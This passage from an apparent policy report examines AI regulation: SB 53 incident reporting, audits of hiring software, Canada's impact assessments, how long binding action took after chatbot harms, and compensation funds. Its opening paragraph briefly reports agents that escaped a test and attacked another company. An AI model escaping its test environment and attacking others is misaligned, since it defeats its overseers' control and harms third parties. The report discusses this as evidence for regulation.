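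The office says SB 53 was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is reasonable, since a regulator that receives thousands of trivial reports may overlook the serious one. But it is serious when agents escape from a test and attack another company, and a law meant to warn the state about dangerous models should cover such incidents even if nobody is hurt. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the hack. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024.

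Nobody outside government seems to know how many reports companies have filed. LegiScan's *Bill Text* shows that SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law. Legislators and the governor can see them, but even their copies may have parts removed (CalMatters, 2025). The first yearly summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The EU also seems to have no public count.

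An empty summary would not show that no incidents had occurred. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". The state could make the summary more useful by also counting the reports it received but judged to fall below the threshold.

Outsiders can check the published frameworks more easily. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that the company's framework required. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied. The group had no access to the company, but it could make a specific allegation by comparing the release with the published framework.

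The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for better laws later. The law lets companies choose their own safety practices but allows the government to check what they say. The report also concludes that California needs to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. So far, the state has learned more about the gaps in its law from the hack than from any published incident report.

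California is considering stricter rules. Chen's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked for a stronger SB 53 in August. In September, Newsom ordered new safety plans that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting recommendations appeared in November and are still only proposals. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists wider incident reporting, safety standards set by the state, independent testing during training and after release, and a power to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency.

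### Audits and impact assessments

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The first audits are not due until 2028, so the best evidence about compulsory auditing comes from audits of an older kind of software.

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers who use automated hiring software to have it audited for bias and to publish a summary. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If the software passes 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. US employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

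For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers, fewer than 5 per cent, and the required notices to applicants from 13. Employers largely decide for themselves whether their software plays a big enough part in hiring for the law to apply, so a missing report does not show whether an employer broke the law or was exempt.

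Nearly all the published audits had ratios above 0.8. The software may have been fair, but an employer with a bad result could also have stopped using it or decided that the law did not apply. The published audits are therefore weak evidence about hiring software in general. Enforcement was also weak. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible problems at the same companies.

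Hiring software is much easier to audit than a chatbot because it has only one task. Wang and Barocas point out that a second auditor can reproduce the results. Chatbots have no equivalent of the impact ratio that would cover medical advice, fiction and computer code.

Illinois avoids this problem by having auditors check whether the developer has complied with the law, including the duty to follow its own safety framework. The law also sets rules for auditors' access and for publishing results (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Compliance should be higher than in New York City, because the law covers only a few large companies, which can't easily claim to be exempt. But this kind of audit may reveal less about harm, because a developer could pass every year by following a lax framework.

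The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. California has tried to deal with this with two recent laws. One creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, and the other sets up a framework for organisations that verify the safety of AI systems.

Since 2020, Canada has required its federal agencies to complete an impact assessment before using software to make or support decisions about people. Agency staff answer a questionnaire, and the score puts the system at one of four levels. Higher levels require stronger safeguards, such as outside review and a human who makes the final decision. The agency must then publish the assessment.

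In 2024 a team led by Joanna Redden listed about 300 automated systems in Canadian government, when agencies had published fewer than 20 assessments. Many of those systems were probably exempt, for instance because they were older than the rule or did not make decisions about individuals. Nobody seems to have checked whether the published assessments correctly predicted later problems, so Canada's experience can't show whether filling in the questionnaire reduces harm. It would not be difficult to compare each agency's answers with the complaints and appeals it received over the next few years.

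### How long binding action took

Italy acted fastest. On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some customers' payment details. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. The authority also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on personal data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it on 28 April, after adding privacy information, a way for people to object to the use of their data, and a question about age.

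The authority could act quickly because EU privacy law already existed and did not require proof that anyone had been injured. The order clearly changed the product, but its effect on harm is less certain because a 12-year-old can easily give a false age.

Lawsuits have taken much longer. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother sued Character.AI and Google that October, and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026. No court ruled on whether the chatbot had caused his death. In November 2025, before the settlement, Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. The threat of liability may have prompted this change, but the company was also under pressure from regulators and the press.

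US states have begun to sue as well. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, and Virginia and Oregon later sued over Grok's images. These cases do not yet appear to have produced a binding order, but states can at least sue on behalf of people who don't know they were harmed. According to IRMI, only the state attorney general can enforce New York's RAISE Act, and victims have no right to sue under it.

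Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to give chatbot companies a duty of care towards children. The companies would have to guard against reasonably foreseeable harms, test for them and publish the results. Families could rely on the duty in court. The group argues that voluntary promises are not enough, since large AI companies have kept only about half of the safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023.

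The EU's ban on "nudification" apps, which make sexual images of real people without their consent, began to apply on 2 December 2026. Comments in the Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) show that Spain was pushing for a ban in the weeks after the Grok scandal. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) records that members approved the Omnibus, which contains the ban, by 423 votes to 57 in June. Indonesia and Malaysia acted much sooner, temporarily blocking Grok in January.

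| Case | First known harm | Binding action | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's order against ChatGPT | March 2023 | Order, March 2023 | 10 days |
| Sewell Setzer's family and Character.AI | February 2024 | Settlement, January 2026 | About 23 months |
| US states' suits over Grok | Late 2025 | None apparent | At least 11 months |
| EU nudification ban, counted from Grok's images | Late 2025 | Ban, December 2026 | About 11 months |
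| EU nudification ban, counted from the first deepfake pornography | 2017 | Ban, December 2026 | About nine years |

These cases are all prominent, so a typical delay can't be inferred from them. They suggest that an authority acts fastest when it can use an existing law and doesn't have to prove that the product caused an injury. The EU took nine years to ban a harm that was obvious from the start, so a lack of foresight is unlikely to explain the delay.

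The ban combines prediction and monitoring. It covers apps made for this purpose. It also covers general image generators if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system and the provider lacks adequate safeguards to prevent them and to correct misuse that people observe or report. A company that never tests its generator can therefore still break the law, as can one that tests it before release but ignores later complaints.

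The Omnibus also makes it legally easier to test whether generators can produce sexual images of children. It clarifies that the ban does not prohibit such red teaming where national law gives testers a defence. The ban is days old, so there is no evidence yet of its effect. It will probably work better against companies that run their own image generators than against people who download a model and remove its safeguards.

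### Compensation funds or earlier rules

Bronwyn Howell, a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that rules made in advance can do much. In a report summarised in HealthExec's *4 points crucial to the nimble regulation of GenAI*, Howell argues that risk management "cannot prevent harm arising from outcomes that cannot be known". Howell wants regulators to accept that some harm is inevitable and to consider setting up insurance funds, perhaps international ones, to compensate the people harmed.

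Economists have long distinguished risk, where people know what could happen and roughly how likely it is, from uncertainty, where they do not. AEI's *Harm, Safety, Effective AI Risk Management, and Regulation* (2024) says that before people can manage a harm, they must be able to define it, detect it and design something that prevents it at a reasonable cost. Developers cannot do this under uncertainty, when they have not thought of the harm, so formal risk management deals mainly with harms people have already encountered.

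This is true of some harms, but people had foreseen the best-known chatbot failures. The companies needed a reason to act on those warnings, and a compensation fund might or might not give them one.

One big advantage of a fund is that it can work without a forecast. Suppose, with invented figures, that chatbots have 100 million users in a country and that 200 people a year make valid claims of £250,000 each. The fund needs £50 million, or 50p per user. If claims triple, it can charge £1.50 the next year, provided that it has enough money to cover the one bad year.

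But if every company pays the same 50p, a careful company saves almost nothing by preventing harm. The fund could charge each company according to the claims against its own products, but this would reward companies whose victims never find out they were harmed. A fund deals well with companies that cannot pay, such as the bankrupt Character.AI, but not with harm that victims fail to notice. Shavell expected liability to fail in both cases.

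Whoever ran a chatbot compensation fund would also have to decide which claims are valid. The United States has compensated people injured by vaccines since the 1980s, using a small tax on each dose. It keeps a list of injuries and presumes the vaccine caused them if they appear within a set time, so most claimants with a listed injury do not have to prove the cause. Medical research supports that list. No comparable research shows how often chatbots cause psychosis or suicide, so a chatbot fund would either reject many genuine victims or pay many people chatbots had not harmed.

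Money also comes too late for some harms. Even according to the AEI post, regulators may have to stop a release when a catastrophe is possible and "waiting and learning" is no longer prudent. Howell compares generative AI with the first cars and argues that people who refuse to travel until nobody can be hurt will make no progress. Collingridge used the car to argue almost the opposite, that waiting makes a technology hard to change.

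Belli (2026), who helped found a team at Twitter that studied the ethics of its algorithms, argues in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* that governments let the harms of social media grow by leaving the companies to investigate themselves. The companies gave outside researchers access to data when it suited them and later withdrew it. In 2021, Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political advertising, and in 2023 Twitter ended free data access for academics.

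Belli thinks AI regulation is repeating this mistake. Under both the EU AI Act and SB 53, the developer mostly chooses its own tests and publishes its own conclusions. Outsiders have even less evidence than they had with social media, because only the user and the company can see a private conversation with a chatbot. Belli prefers the way the EU regulates food, where the law defines what is safe and public inspectors take samples.

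The comparison with food works better for some harms than for others. An inspector can measure bacteria in a sample of milk against a legal limit, and could count how often an image generator makes forbidden pictures, but there is no agreed limit for how much a chatbot may flatter a lonely person. It is still uncertain how much social media harmed teenagers, so its history is better evidence that outsiders need access to data than that any particular rule would have prevented harm.

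Howell partly agrees with Belli and sees some benefit in letting independent evaluators examine models and training data. A fund could provide some of the evidence Belli wants by requiring a company to hand over the full conversation whenever a user makes a claim, and by letting researchers study the conversations with the claimants' consent. The researchers would then have records of both what the chatbot said and what happened to the person afterwards, a combination that company logs and incident databases usually lack.
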